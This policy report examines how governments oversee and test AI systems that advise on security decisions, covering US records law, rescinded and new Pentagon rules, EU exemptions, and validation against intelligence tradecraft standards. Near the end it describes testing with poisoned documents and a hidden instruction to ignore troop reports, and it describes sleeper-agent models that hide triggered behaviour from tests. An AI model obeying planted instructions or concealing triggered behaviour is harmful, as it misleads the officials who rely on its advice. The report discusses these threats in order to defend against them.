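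If the analyst takes all the blame, the simple view produces the unfairness that Elish describes. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, argue that a human approval step is not enough for responsible oversight, and that accountable people also need the information, time and authority to challenge a result or suspend the system. McDonald had the title of chairman but did not know where the explanations came from and could not get his objections acted on. It would be fairer to hold each person responsible for what they controlled. The analyst would answer for skipping a check she had time to make, and the commander for setting a deadline that left no time for one.

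### Why courts seldom reach foreign policy advice

The grantees could sue because they had lost money that a court order could help restore. Congress had also specified by law who decided on grants and whose advice that person had to hear, so McMahon could compare what DOGE did with what the law required.

A court rarely finds anything similar in advice on foreign policy. Suppose a foreign minister drops an offer to mediate in a border dispute because an AI system predicts that mediation will fail, and a war follows. The victims can hardly prove that the offer would have prevented the war. The minister was probably free to make or withdraw the offer, and to take advice from anyone.

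Courts may be unable to protect the advisers even in domestic policy. The humanities plaintiffs had also challenged the closure of programmes and the loss of staff at the agency, but McMahon dismissed those claims early in the case. She held that the plaintiffs had no right to bring the claims and that the claims were not suitable for a court to decide. Her final ruling reversed the grant decisions but could not bring back the specialists.

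Advice within the White House is even harder to scrutinize. The main American laws for challenging an agency's decisions and requesting its documents generally do not cover the president's office. DOGE formally belongs to that office, and McMahon quotes another judge's complaint that it claimed to be an agency only "when it is convenient". She avoided the problem by asking whether DOGE had any legal power over the grants, and found that it had none. That approach would seldom work for decisions about diplomacy or war, because the Constitution and Congress give the president wide discretion in both.

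### What secrecy adds

The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from *The Double Black Box* (2025) by the law professor Ashley Deeks, describes a "double unaccountability" in national security. Secrecy already makes mistakes hard for outsiders to trace. After an American drone strike that kills civilians, for example, they may not know whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. AI makes the cause of an error harder to find, even for insiders. Judges seldom hear such cases and tend to defer to the government when they do. Members of Congress can sometimes learn about secret programmes but have struggled to understand and supervise technically complex ones.

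In secret operations, government lawyers do some of the work that judges do elsewhere. Before a raid, a lawyer can ask the officials who planned it what they know and why they believe it. Deeks argues that AI weakens this check because lawyers cannot easily learn which factors a system weighs, or whether its training data includes material the government collected illegally. Power moves to the engineers, who build values into a system when they decide which outcomes it should prioritise.

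Suppose an engineer has to set how confident a system must be before it lists a person as an enemy fighter. A threshold of 70 per cent will produce a longer list than 90 per cent, with more civilians on it. Lawyers and commanders should decide how much doubt is acceptable, but the threshold is only a number in the software, and they may never learn that someone chose it.

Deeks acknowledges that lawyers misunderstood machines before AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once gave the court that supervises surveillance a false account of how the National Security Agency's tools worked, because the office had not understood them. She expects AI to make such errors common, and wants lawyers and military operators to insist on working with engineers as they build and test a system.

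Her argument fits purpose-built systems better than chatbots. Fox did not need an engineer to set his criterion, a plain English sentence that any competent lawyer could have challenged on sight. With a general-purpose language model, whoever writes the question has much of the power, and the company that trained the model has some. An agency's lawyers can read a question more easily than a threshold in software code, as long as someone shows it to them. They would find it harder to examine the company's choices, and outsiders would find it harder still, because the American freedom of information law does not apply to contractors.

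### Are the president's chatbot conversations public records?

After TIME reported that President Trump had consulted Grok about Venezuela, the Democratic congressmen Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to him on 28 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, they argued that the questions he and his staff ask chatbots on official business, and the answers, are presidential records that the White House must keep.

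They relied on the Presidential Records Act of 1978. The act transferred ownership of a president's official records from him to the public, and it covers material that he or his staff create or receive in the course of their duties. A typed question about how Venezuelans would react to their president's capture seems to fit that description easily. Trump's questions about his legacy are less clearly covered, since he might call them personal.

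Raskin and Garcia's letter names Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026). They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November, including a description of Trump's use of chatbots and of any use in front of outsiders such as Musk. They also asked whether the companies can read the conversations or train models on them, and whether the White House keeps conversations held on commercial services outside its records system. The last answer could determine whether any record of the Grok session exists. If Trump used someone else's account, the White House may never have had a copy.

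A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, according to The Korea Times. The reply does not address whether the administration thinks the law covers chatbot conversations, which was the point in dispute. Raskin and Garcia were the senior minority members of their committees when they wrote, so they could request the briefing but could not compel it.

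The National Archives, which oversees federal records, advises government departments to keep an AI exchange as a record if they rely on it to make a decision or conduct official business, or if they put the results into an official system (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). But each agency decides when an exchange stops being a personal convenience and becomes a record.

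Advisers may find that line hard to draw. A desk officer might ask a chatbot to summarise ten diplomatic cables before a meeting and give different advice because of what the summary left out. She may think she used it only to save time. If the advice proves disastrous, an inquiry will find her memo and perhaps the cables, but not the summary that explains the mistake. A stricter rule could require officials to keep every chatbot exchange on government business. This would spare them the judgment, but it might tempt those who value their privacy to use their own phones.

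Keeping a record does not guarantee that anyone will see it in time. The Presidential Records Act provides for the release of records after a president leaves office, so the public could wait years to read what Trump asked Grok. Neither the text of the exchange nor any technical log would show how much weight he gave the answer. Investigators would have to question Trump or the people who were in the room.

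## Which rules cover AI that advises rather than decides?

Few published rules on security AI clearly apply to a system that only gives advice. The most detailed American rules did, but President Trump rescinded them in June 2026 and ordered officials to write replacements. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons applies only to weapons, and European AI law excludes national security. The British defence ministry's rules cover advisory systems, but the ministry itself checks whether its staff follow them.

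### The framework of October 2024

American agencies work under two sets of AI rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that oversees agencies, writes the rules for ordinary government systems. Separate rules apply to national security systems, which by law include those that handle classified information, support intelligence work or help command troops. The rules that apply when an analyst asks an AI about a foreign leader may therefore depend on which computer the analyst uses.

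OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers AI that advises. Its strictest requirements apply when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards and train the staff who operate it. But the memorandum excludes AI that is part of a national security system.

For national security systems, the Biden administration issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* in October 2024. The framework classed a use of AI as high-impact if the output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security. Using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis automatically counted as high-impact. The framework also barred agencies from circulating an intelligence report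 based solely on AI output without a prominent warning to readers.

Suppose a military command had wanted to use a chatbot to estimate how a rival would react to naval exercises, and had planned to rely mainly on its answers. Under the framework, the command would first have had to test the chatbot in realistic conditions and show that it suited the task better than the alternatives, including asking the desk officers. Where practicable, someone outside the development team would also have evaluated it. The command would also have had to guard against automation bias and drop the chatbot if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

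These rules had large gaps. Each agency decided whether an output was a principal basis for a decision, so the requirements might not apply to a chatbot that officials described as one source among several. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a year at a time if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Nobody outside the government could sue to enforce the rules. They also covered only AI used as part of a national security system, so they probably did not apply to a president asking a commercial chatbot a question.

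The framework was probably still in force when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated in spring 2026, but its rule on warnings did not stop the report. The rule came close to describing that case, since a chatbot had both identified the cargo and formatted the report. But the analyst had started from real intelligence about the ship's manifest, so the command could have argued that the report was not based "solely" on AI.

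On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework almost certainly ended too, since it existed to carry out the Biden memorandum.

### Speed first

The Pentagon had already changed direction by then. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department. He ordered officials to get the latest AI models to users within 30 days of public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

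The strategy covers AI advice, but mainly to expand its use. One of its seven leading projects will develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps leading to a strike). Officials must measure how quickly they deploy systems, how much people use them and how the systems affect missions. The strategy sets no minimum accuracy for advice, but it does require benchmarks for "objectivity", which Hegseth links to removing ideological bias from models.

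Hegseth's reason is that military AI is a race, and moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what their users intend. He has described obstacles in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) criticise the administration's approach but agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They report that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while developers update their models every few months.

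A 30-day deadline creates the opposite problem for advice. An agency can check a model's translations in a month, but it has to wait six months to learn how well the model forecasts events six months ahead. By then the agency will have replaced the model several times.

NSPM-11 extended the push for faster adoption to all the security agencies. The White House justified it by saying that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and made the military dependent on single suppliers, while rivals developed military AI with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum applies to all AI the agencies adopt, so it covers systems that only advise. The systems must be reliable and controllable, and agencies must test them, but the memorandum does not specify how accurate advice must be or when a specialist must review it.

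Trump left those details to later documents. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods to the White House for review. OMB and the committee that oversees national security systems had until 3 September to issue a new policy on AI in those systems. The policy was to be as consistent with OMB's civilian rules, M-25-21, as they thought appropriate. If they followed those rules closely, many of the 2024 requirements could return under another name. The memorandum does not require them to publish the policy, so outsiders may not learn what it requires of AI advice.

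### Who would do the testing?

Kane and Chaudhry approve of standard testing methods but argue that the memorandum names no office to run the tests and provides no money for them. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Their article wrongly attributes the 30-day deadline to the presidential memorandum; the Pentagon's January strategy set that deadline. But other evidence supports their concern about testing capacity.

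The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts. The GAO also surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including tools to improve tactical decisions. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon set out principles encouraging such monitoring in a 2021 memo, but the director of the GAO review said a memo has less force than a department instruction. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is.

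The Pentagon's main office for testing weapons is also short of staff. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025 and that it has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. Congress provided for a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI models and a committee to assign responsibility for oversight. By August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three, even though a statute binds it more firmly than a memo does.

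The Pentagon has specific rules for AI-generated software. Since 8 September, its developers have had to treat such code as unverified and review it before use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also record which models and versions they used. Neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 sets similar requirements for an analyst who pastes an AI-generated paragraph into an intelligence report.

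### Where a weapon begins

The Pentagon's best-known AI rule is Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and last revised it in 2023. Under the directive, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*). It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and makes senior officials responsible for overseeing the weapons.

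The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably excludes most decision-support software. Maven, for example, recommends a target, an officer approves it, and a separate aircraft or missile carries out the strike.

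The distinction between advising and deciding can put the lighter rules on the more consequential system. A drone that picks its own target may need senior officials' approval before the military can develop or use it, while software that recommends 1,000 targets in a day may not, because a person approves each one. If that person has only seconds to decide, the software may have nearly as much influence over who dies as the drone.

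The directive's scope may soon change, because NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Officials could bring targeting software under the directive or relax the rules for weapons. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the rules will be relaxed, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, argues in The Cipher Brief that the directive's standards should apply to general-purpose models in any critical mission. He wants the government to approve a model for a specific task, with statistical evidence that it does it well, instead of declaring it safe for government use in general. His proposal would work well for tasks such as recognising a vehicle in an image, because testers know what the image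 shows. It would be much harder to apply to advice on whether a rival will back down.

### Contracts in place of law

Little law covers AI advice, but contracts can also set limits. AI companies usually publish policies on what customers may do with their models, and some have tried to hold the Pentagon to similar restrictions. The most serious dispute was with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which insisted on the right to restrict the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers it regards as a security threat. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies approved for its most classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

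Hegseth's January strategy calls for models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

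The two orders address different powers. A contract that forbids the military to use a company's model for choosing targets would conflict with the January strategy, even if the company had no means of enforcing it. A company that allows every lawful use but can switch its model off remotely would have the control that NSPM-11 is meant to prevent. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the government to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements.

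OpenAI also reached an agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. According to the excerpts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control.

The case for letting companies set limits is that they know their models' weaknesses and can act faster than legislators. A developer may have seen its model make confident mistakes that a general has not seen, and it has good reason not to want that model choosing whom to kill. Contracts can also protect the public until legislators update the law. Kane and Chaudhry interpret Anthropic's position as a sign that the company did not trust the government to ensure its models were used appropriately and lawfully.

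The state objects that companies should not make military policy. Voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, but not a company's board. A commander also cannot rely on a tool if its maker might withdraw it during an operation because the company disapproves of the war. With eight suppliers, the military could face eight different sets of restrictions, which the companies could change at each contract renewal.

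The government's case is strongest against a remote off switch, because the company could use it in the middle of a battle. Its case against written limits is weaker, since the government can read them before signing and buy elsewhere. Kane and Chaudhry also see problems in leaving such core policy to companies, but they argue that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge of proper use. They warn that the Pentagon now has an incentive to choose the suppliers that impose the fewest limits, while it cannot independently check what they deliver.

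Allowing "any lawful use" of AI protects people only as well as the law does. The laws of war still apply to a strike that AI recommended, but few laws restrict how much a government may rely on AI for advice. Anthropic's limits covered autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so AI advice would have remained almost unrestricted even if the Pentagon had accepted all of them. They would not have stopped an analyst from trusting a chatbot's guess about a ship's cargo, or kept Claude out of Central Command's targeting in Iran, because a person still formally approved the strikes.

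### Europe's exclusions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by governments or private contractors. Lawmakers justified the exemption mainly by arguing that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

The word "exclusively" matters because many systems have several uses. A company that sells a chatbot for both civilian and military purposes still has to follow the act's rules for the civilian market. But an intelligence agency can use the same chatbot for security work without meeting the act's requirements for users.

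Removing the exemption would do little to regulate AI advice on foreign policy. The act reserves its strictest requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight, mostly for a list of high-risk uses. The list covers some systems that only advise, such as AI that helps judges research facts and law, but not those that advise ministers on foreign policy. A system that predicts how a neighbouring country will respond to a fishing dispute could therefore escape the high-risk rules even if it had nothing to do with national security.

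The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. A state can therefore choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies.

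Britain has gone further for its own military with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including systems that only support decisions. Staff must assess a system's risks, including ethical ones, and test it throughout its life. A senior officer in each major part of the ministry is responsible for making sure they do.

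JSP 936 is an internal instruction, so Parliament did not pass it and the ministry can change it. It also applies only to defence. It would require testing a commercial chatbot before a military planner could ask it whether a rival is bluffing, but not before the prime minister asked it the same question.

The table compares the main rules. "Binding" here includes orders that a government can enforce only on its own staff.

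| Rule | Binding? | Covers advice? | Requires testing? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security framework, 2024 | Yes, until June 2026 | Yes, if a principal basis for a risky decision | Yes, in realistic conditions | The agency's own AI officer and board |
| OMB M-25-21 | Yes, for agencies | Yes, outside national security systems | Yes, for high-impact uses | The agency, which reports to OMB |
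| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Mostly no | Yes, for weapons | Senior Pentagon officials |
| Department of War strategy | Yes, within the Pentagon | Yes, mainly to expand its use | Sets no accuracy standard for advice | The Pentagon's AI office |
| White House memorandum NSPM-11 | Yes, for security agencies | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with methods left to agencies | Agency heads |
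| "Any lawful use" contracts | Yes, for both parties | Allow any lawful advice | Depends on the contract | The Pentagon |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not for security purposes | Not for security purposes | Nobody, for exempt uses |
| Council of Europe convention | For states that ratify it, once in force | Not for defence; optional for national security | Not for exempt uses | Each state, for exempt uses |
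| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes, within the defence ministry | Yes | Yes | The ministry's own senior officers |

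## How can an AI system be tested against an institution's own standards?

Few current rules specify how good AI advice has to be. Governments could settle this with standards they already have. Under one proposal, an AI system would have to meet an institution's standards for its human analysts, on that institution's own tasks, before it could inform a security decision. Testing whether a system is fit for a stated use in its real setting is usually called validation.

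A foreign ministry could, for example, have a chatbot write reports from last year's cables and ask the people who grade its analysts' reports to grade these too. The ministry would learn more from this than from a public benchmark score, because a model that does well on maths problems may still be unable to tell a rumour from a reliable report.

### Who proposes this?

The closest published example is probably *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) by Gerald McMahon, a US intelligence analyst. He took two of the US intelligence agencies' standards and worked out what an AI tool would have to do for an analyst to use it and still meet them. He designed the criteria for an experiment but reported no results. He also wants the agencies' rules to require analysts to rely on their own judgment and be able to explain it, so an analyst would remain responsible even if the tool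 had met the criteria.

In Britain, the eavesdropping agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers, commissioned a study from the Alan Turing Institute. The resulting report, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), recommends that a central programme accredit systems that meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency and come with a record of their known biases. Each organisation would then test a system on its own problem, and the programme would accredit that testing process too. A system might pass a test for sorting intercepted messages and still need another before anyone used it to assess the chances of a coup.

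Two American proposals start from military systems. One comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to require certification of AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. The supplier would have to show that its system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. The supplier would also have to provide a "model card", a standard document listing gaps in the training data, known failures, and uses for which the system is not certified. ARI is mainly concerned with AI that selects and attacks targets, so its standards come from engineering rather than from analysts' work.

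*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers systems that advise commanders. They want purchasing standards across the Pentagon, more money for testing, and simulated "military ranges" where testers can watch a system under time pressure. One of their main criteria is whether the system faithfully follows its operators' intent. This differs from an analyst's standards, since a system could do exactly what a commander wanted and still misjudge the enemy.

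The proposals also differ in when the test happens. Some call for a certificate before purchase, when the government can still refuse to pay, but the supplier usually cannot test on secret files. Others call for a test inside the agency, which can use those files but has by then spent the money and announced the project. A careful government would probably want both tests.

The CIA plans to use AI to check its analysts' drafts against tradecraft standards, the reverse of testing AI against them. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would do this, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Such a check could catch a missing source description. But if one model helps write a draft and a similar model checks it, the second may well miss the first one's errors.

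Nobody seems to have settled how to test an AI system against an institution's own standards. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit poses this as an open research question. The unit considers language models too useful to ignore, but notes that they can invent sources and give different answers to identical questions, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same.

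### Turning Directive 203 into tests

The American standards are formally called Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also follow nine standards of tradecraft, meaning the working methods of the profession. The table pairs each of the nine with something testers could check in an AI-written draft.

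| Tradecraft standard | A possible check on an AI draft |
|---|---|
| Describes the quality and credibility of sources and methods | Each cited document exists, supports the claim, and is as reliable as the draft suggests |
| Expresses and explains uncertainty | Events it calls "likely" happen 55 to 80 per cent of the time |
| Separates information from assumptions and judgments | Graders can trace every stated fact to a document |
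| Analyses alternatives | The draft covers the explanations that specialists listed beforehand |
| Is relevant to the customer and addresses implications | Officials find it useful without knowing who wrote it |
| Argues clearly and logically | The draft includes important evidence against its own conclusion |
| Explains changes in judgment | Repeated runs on the same evidence agree, and new evidence explains any change |
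| Makes accurate judgments | Its judgments prove right, and it does not dodge hard questions |
| Uses effective visuals where appropriate | Charts and maps match the underlying data |

Directive 203 does not mention AI, but McMahon thinks its requirement to describe "methodologies" is broad enough to cover an AI tool. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a separate directive on the agencies' use of AI, refers the problem of analytic bias to Directive 203. Directive 203 also requires each American agency to evaluate its own reports against the standards, and the people who do this could grade AI drafts mixed in with human ones.

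Some checks take little effort. For example, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because a confidence level describes the evidence and a probability describes the event. Simple software could find most breaches of that rule. Most of the other checks need a specialist with time to read.

To test how a system describes its sources, graders could take 100 claims from its drafts and check that the document behind each one exists and supports the claim. They would also check how the draft describes the source, since it might attribute to "an official with direct access" something that the file attributes to the official's cousin. A harder test would be based on Curveball, the informant who falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile weapons plants. Testers would give the system five reports that all rest on one informant and see whether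 it treats them as five independent sources.

McMahon illustrates the separation of fact from assumption with a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The report records that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way up a one-way street and pulled over at the roadside. A tool that writes only that he drove "evasively" fails, because it has replaced what the surveillance team saw with an interpretation. A tool may suggest that he was trying to escape surveillance if it lists the facts separately and cites a source on how people do that. Testers then add a second report establishing that somebody else was driving, and a sound tool withdraws its conclusion about the suspect.

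On alternatives, McMahon would require a draft to give a plausible second explanation, the assumptions behind it, and the reason it is weaker than the first. A model can produce this format easily, so the content needs checking. A draft on Iraq's aluminium tubes, for example, could have offered two theories about centrifuges and never mentioned rockets. Specialists should therefore write down the explanations they consider serious before they see the draft. Because they will sometimes disagree about which explanations are serious, at least two should grade each draft so that the ministry can see how often they disagree.

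### Does "likely" mean likely?

Directive 203 divides probability into seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). This makes the uncertainty standard the easiest to test with numbers. If an AI system called 200 events "likely" and 92 of them happened, the rate would be 46 per cent, below the directive's range of 55 to 80 per cent for "likely".

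The shortfall could be bad luck. A 95 per cent interval allows for this by giving a range that, over many such tests, would contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. For a share p of n independent judgments, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that gives 0.46 ± 0.07, or about 39 to 53 per cent. At the observed rate of 46 per cent, an official who planned around the system's "likely" events would be wrong more often than right. Even the top of the range is below 55 per cent, so the system fails.

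A smaller test could not have shown this. If the system had made 20 such judgments and 9 had come true, the share would be almost the same, but the range would run from about 23 to 67 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish a good system from a very poor one. If 130 of 200 had come true, the range would be about 58 to 72 per cent, entirely inside the band, so the system would pass.

The calculation assumes that the judgments are independent. If 60 of the 200 concern the same election, one surprise result could make all 60 wrong, and the true uncertainty is much wider than the calculated range. Testers should spread the questions over many countries and subjects.

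A system can also pass this test without being useful. If 60 per cent of the events in the test happen, a system that calls every event "likely" will pass. The ministry also needs a score that rewards distinguishing events that happen from those that don't, such as the squared error used in forecasting tournaments. The directive addresses the same problem in people by telling analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong.

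The ministry may be able to fix a failure. If events the system calls "likely" reliably happen 46 per cent of the time, a translation rule could replace the word with "roughly even chance", which covers 45 to 55 per cent. The ministry would have to check the rule on new cases, because it chose the rule to fit the old ones.

### What does a clean record prove?

Some errors are serious enough that a single one matters, such as wrongly identifying a ship's cargo as nuclear components. Finding no serious errors in 300 independent trials does not prove that the system never makes them.

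A system that makes a serious error in 1 per cent of reports has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing 300 in a row without one. A clean run of 300 is therefore just about compatible with a true error rate of 1 per cent. In a ministry that produces 1,000 AI-assisted reports a year, that rate would mean about 10 serious errors a year.

As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in n trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 divided by n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If a specialist takes 20 minutes to check each trial, 300 trials take 100 hours and 3,000 take 1,000 hours, or about 25 weeks of full-time work. Five specialists could check all 3,000 in five weeks. That is a modest expense for a system that advises on war, but an agency is unlikely to find the time unless it budgets for the work.

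### From a stated use to a system in service

Validation begins with a written description of the use. "Supporting analysts" is too vague to test, but "estimating whether a neighbouring state will respond militarily to a naval exercise within 30 days, for desk officers to read" is specific enough. A specific description also prevents the ministry from later treating a pass as permission for other uses. ARI gives the example of a model trained on aerial images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. For similar reasons, a system that accurately predicts how one neighbour will respond may be wrong about another.

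McMahon suggests a pre-mortem at this stage, in which people imagine that the project has failed and work out why. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use the tool on a developing crisis. A second would look for ways the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure. For the naval exercise, they might foresee that the system has many reports on past exercises that caused trouble and hardly any on those that everyone ignored.

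The testers then collect past cases that the model has not seen. Each case needs a known outcome and the documents that analysts had at the time, with nothing from later. The collection should include cases that ended quietly. If every military exercise in the test led to a clash, a system that always predicts a clash would get them all right.

Before anyone sees a result, the ministry should set the pass mark, define what counts as a serious error, and decide what happens if the result is unclear. Otherwise the officials who bought the system will be tempted to treat a low score as good enough.

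In the next step, human analysts do the same tasks from the same documents, and graders score all the drafts without knowing who wrote which. A system that misses the pass mark may still do better than the staff, which would mean that the staff miss it too. The comparison also needs a large number of reports. If graders find serious errors in 6 of 100 AI reports and 4 of 100 human ones, the AI's true error rate could be anywhere from about 4 percentage points lower than the analysts' to 8 points higher.

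So far the test has used genuine documents, but foreign governments will try to deceive the system. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends testing models on specific missions with hostile prompts, poisoned documents and false citations. A tester might slip a forged cable into the files the system searches, or add a document with a hidden instruction to ignore all reports of troop movements. Human analysts also fall for forgeries, but they do not normally obey instructions hidden in a document.

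People outside the agency should check the testing, because those who built or bought a system want it to pass. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes licensed expert bodies that would review the evidence and carry out or supervise tests. For intelligence work, their staff would need security clearance. Few people have both the clearance and the technical skill, and many of them probably work for the agencies or their suppliers. Letting evaluators from another agency or an allied government choose some of the test cases would partly address this shortage.

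Testing has to continue after the system enters service, because earlier results go out of date as systems change. The Cipher Brief article calls for clear thresholds at which an organisation pauses or removes a tool. Suppose a ministry regrades 30 AI-assisted reports a month and pauses the system if two or more contain a serious error. With a true error rate of 1 per cent, the system would be paused about once in 28 months. If the rate rose to 10 per cent, it would be paused in about four months out of five.

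The test results should also reach the people who use the advice. Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts receive the detailed error rates, reduce them to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine these into one confidence rating. That rating would influence the probability words in the final assessment. A minister would see the usual vocabulary and could request the technical detail.

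One published test in cyber security resembles this procedure. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues based CyberThreat-Eval on the workflow of analysts who track hackers. Models first judged the relevance of 488 articles, then searched 55 web pages for further evidence, and then drafted a report. They sorted the articles adequately but did worse at each later stage. In the drafting stage, no model could identify who was behind a complex attack to a standard that analysts would accept.

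The models in that test included some of GPT-4's generation, so newer ones may well do better. The workflow also came from a single organisation, which has not fully published its experts' criteria. The test still shows the value of scoring each stage separately. A test of sorting alone would have passed models that were unfit to write the report, and a single average score for all three stages could have hidden that weakness.

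### Would human standards catch a machine's mistakes?

Institutions wrote their standards for people, who fail in different ways from AI systems. An analyst may be lazy or too loyal to her department, but she rarely invents a document and cites it with a date and a reference number. Graders also tend to take a well-organised draft as a sign that its author understands the subject, yet the false report about the Chinese ship was in the correct format. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI's confident language and structured arguments make real understanding much harder to assess.

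Tradecraft standards can become a formality even when people do the work. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that formalising them has increased the risk of over-correction and rigidity. Language models are very good at satisfying checklists, so if graders check whether a draft has a paragraph on alternatives, the model will supply one every time.

Supporters of testing can reply that the human standards are a minimum and that testers can add checks for known machine faults. Testers can verify that every citation exists. Because models contradicted themselves on the nuclear benchmark, they can also run each question several times, and reword it without changing its meaning to see whether the answer changes. Graders should give most weight to things that good prose cannot disguise, such as whether the cited documents support the claims and whether the predicted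 events happened.

When several agencies use the same AI model, they can all repeat its errors. If six agencies use a model with a blind spot about one country's navy, the error appears in six sets of reports that seem to confirm one another. A human analyst with the same blind spot would affect only her own reports, and a colleague might notice. Grading reports one at a time will not reveal that they share an error, so evaluators also need to check whether errors have a common cause and how many offices depend on the same model.

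### Old cases, tests and crises

A model's training data may cover the cases in the test. Any recent model can answer that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, because its training data includes the later inquiries. It would appear to outperform the CIA, which judged that they were for centrifuges, without having analysed the evidence.

Unpublished secret files, which intelligence agencies have in plenty, are the best protection against a model having memorized the answers. Testers can also use events that happened after the model's training ended, or change the names and details of old cases. If a model does much better on events from before its training ended than on later ones of similar difficulty, it has probably memorized some of the answers. The safest method is to ask for predictions about future events and wait for the outcomes. But recent cases are few, waiting takes months,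 and changing a country's name removes the specialist knowledge that the test should measure.

A model may also pass a test but behave badly in use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with so that they act normally until a particular trigger appears. Research suggests that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests by people who try to provoke it. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in none of the 300 test documents, the test will not reveal the behaviour. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that researchers have observed this in experiments, which is weaker evidence than finding it in a system that advises a government.

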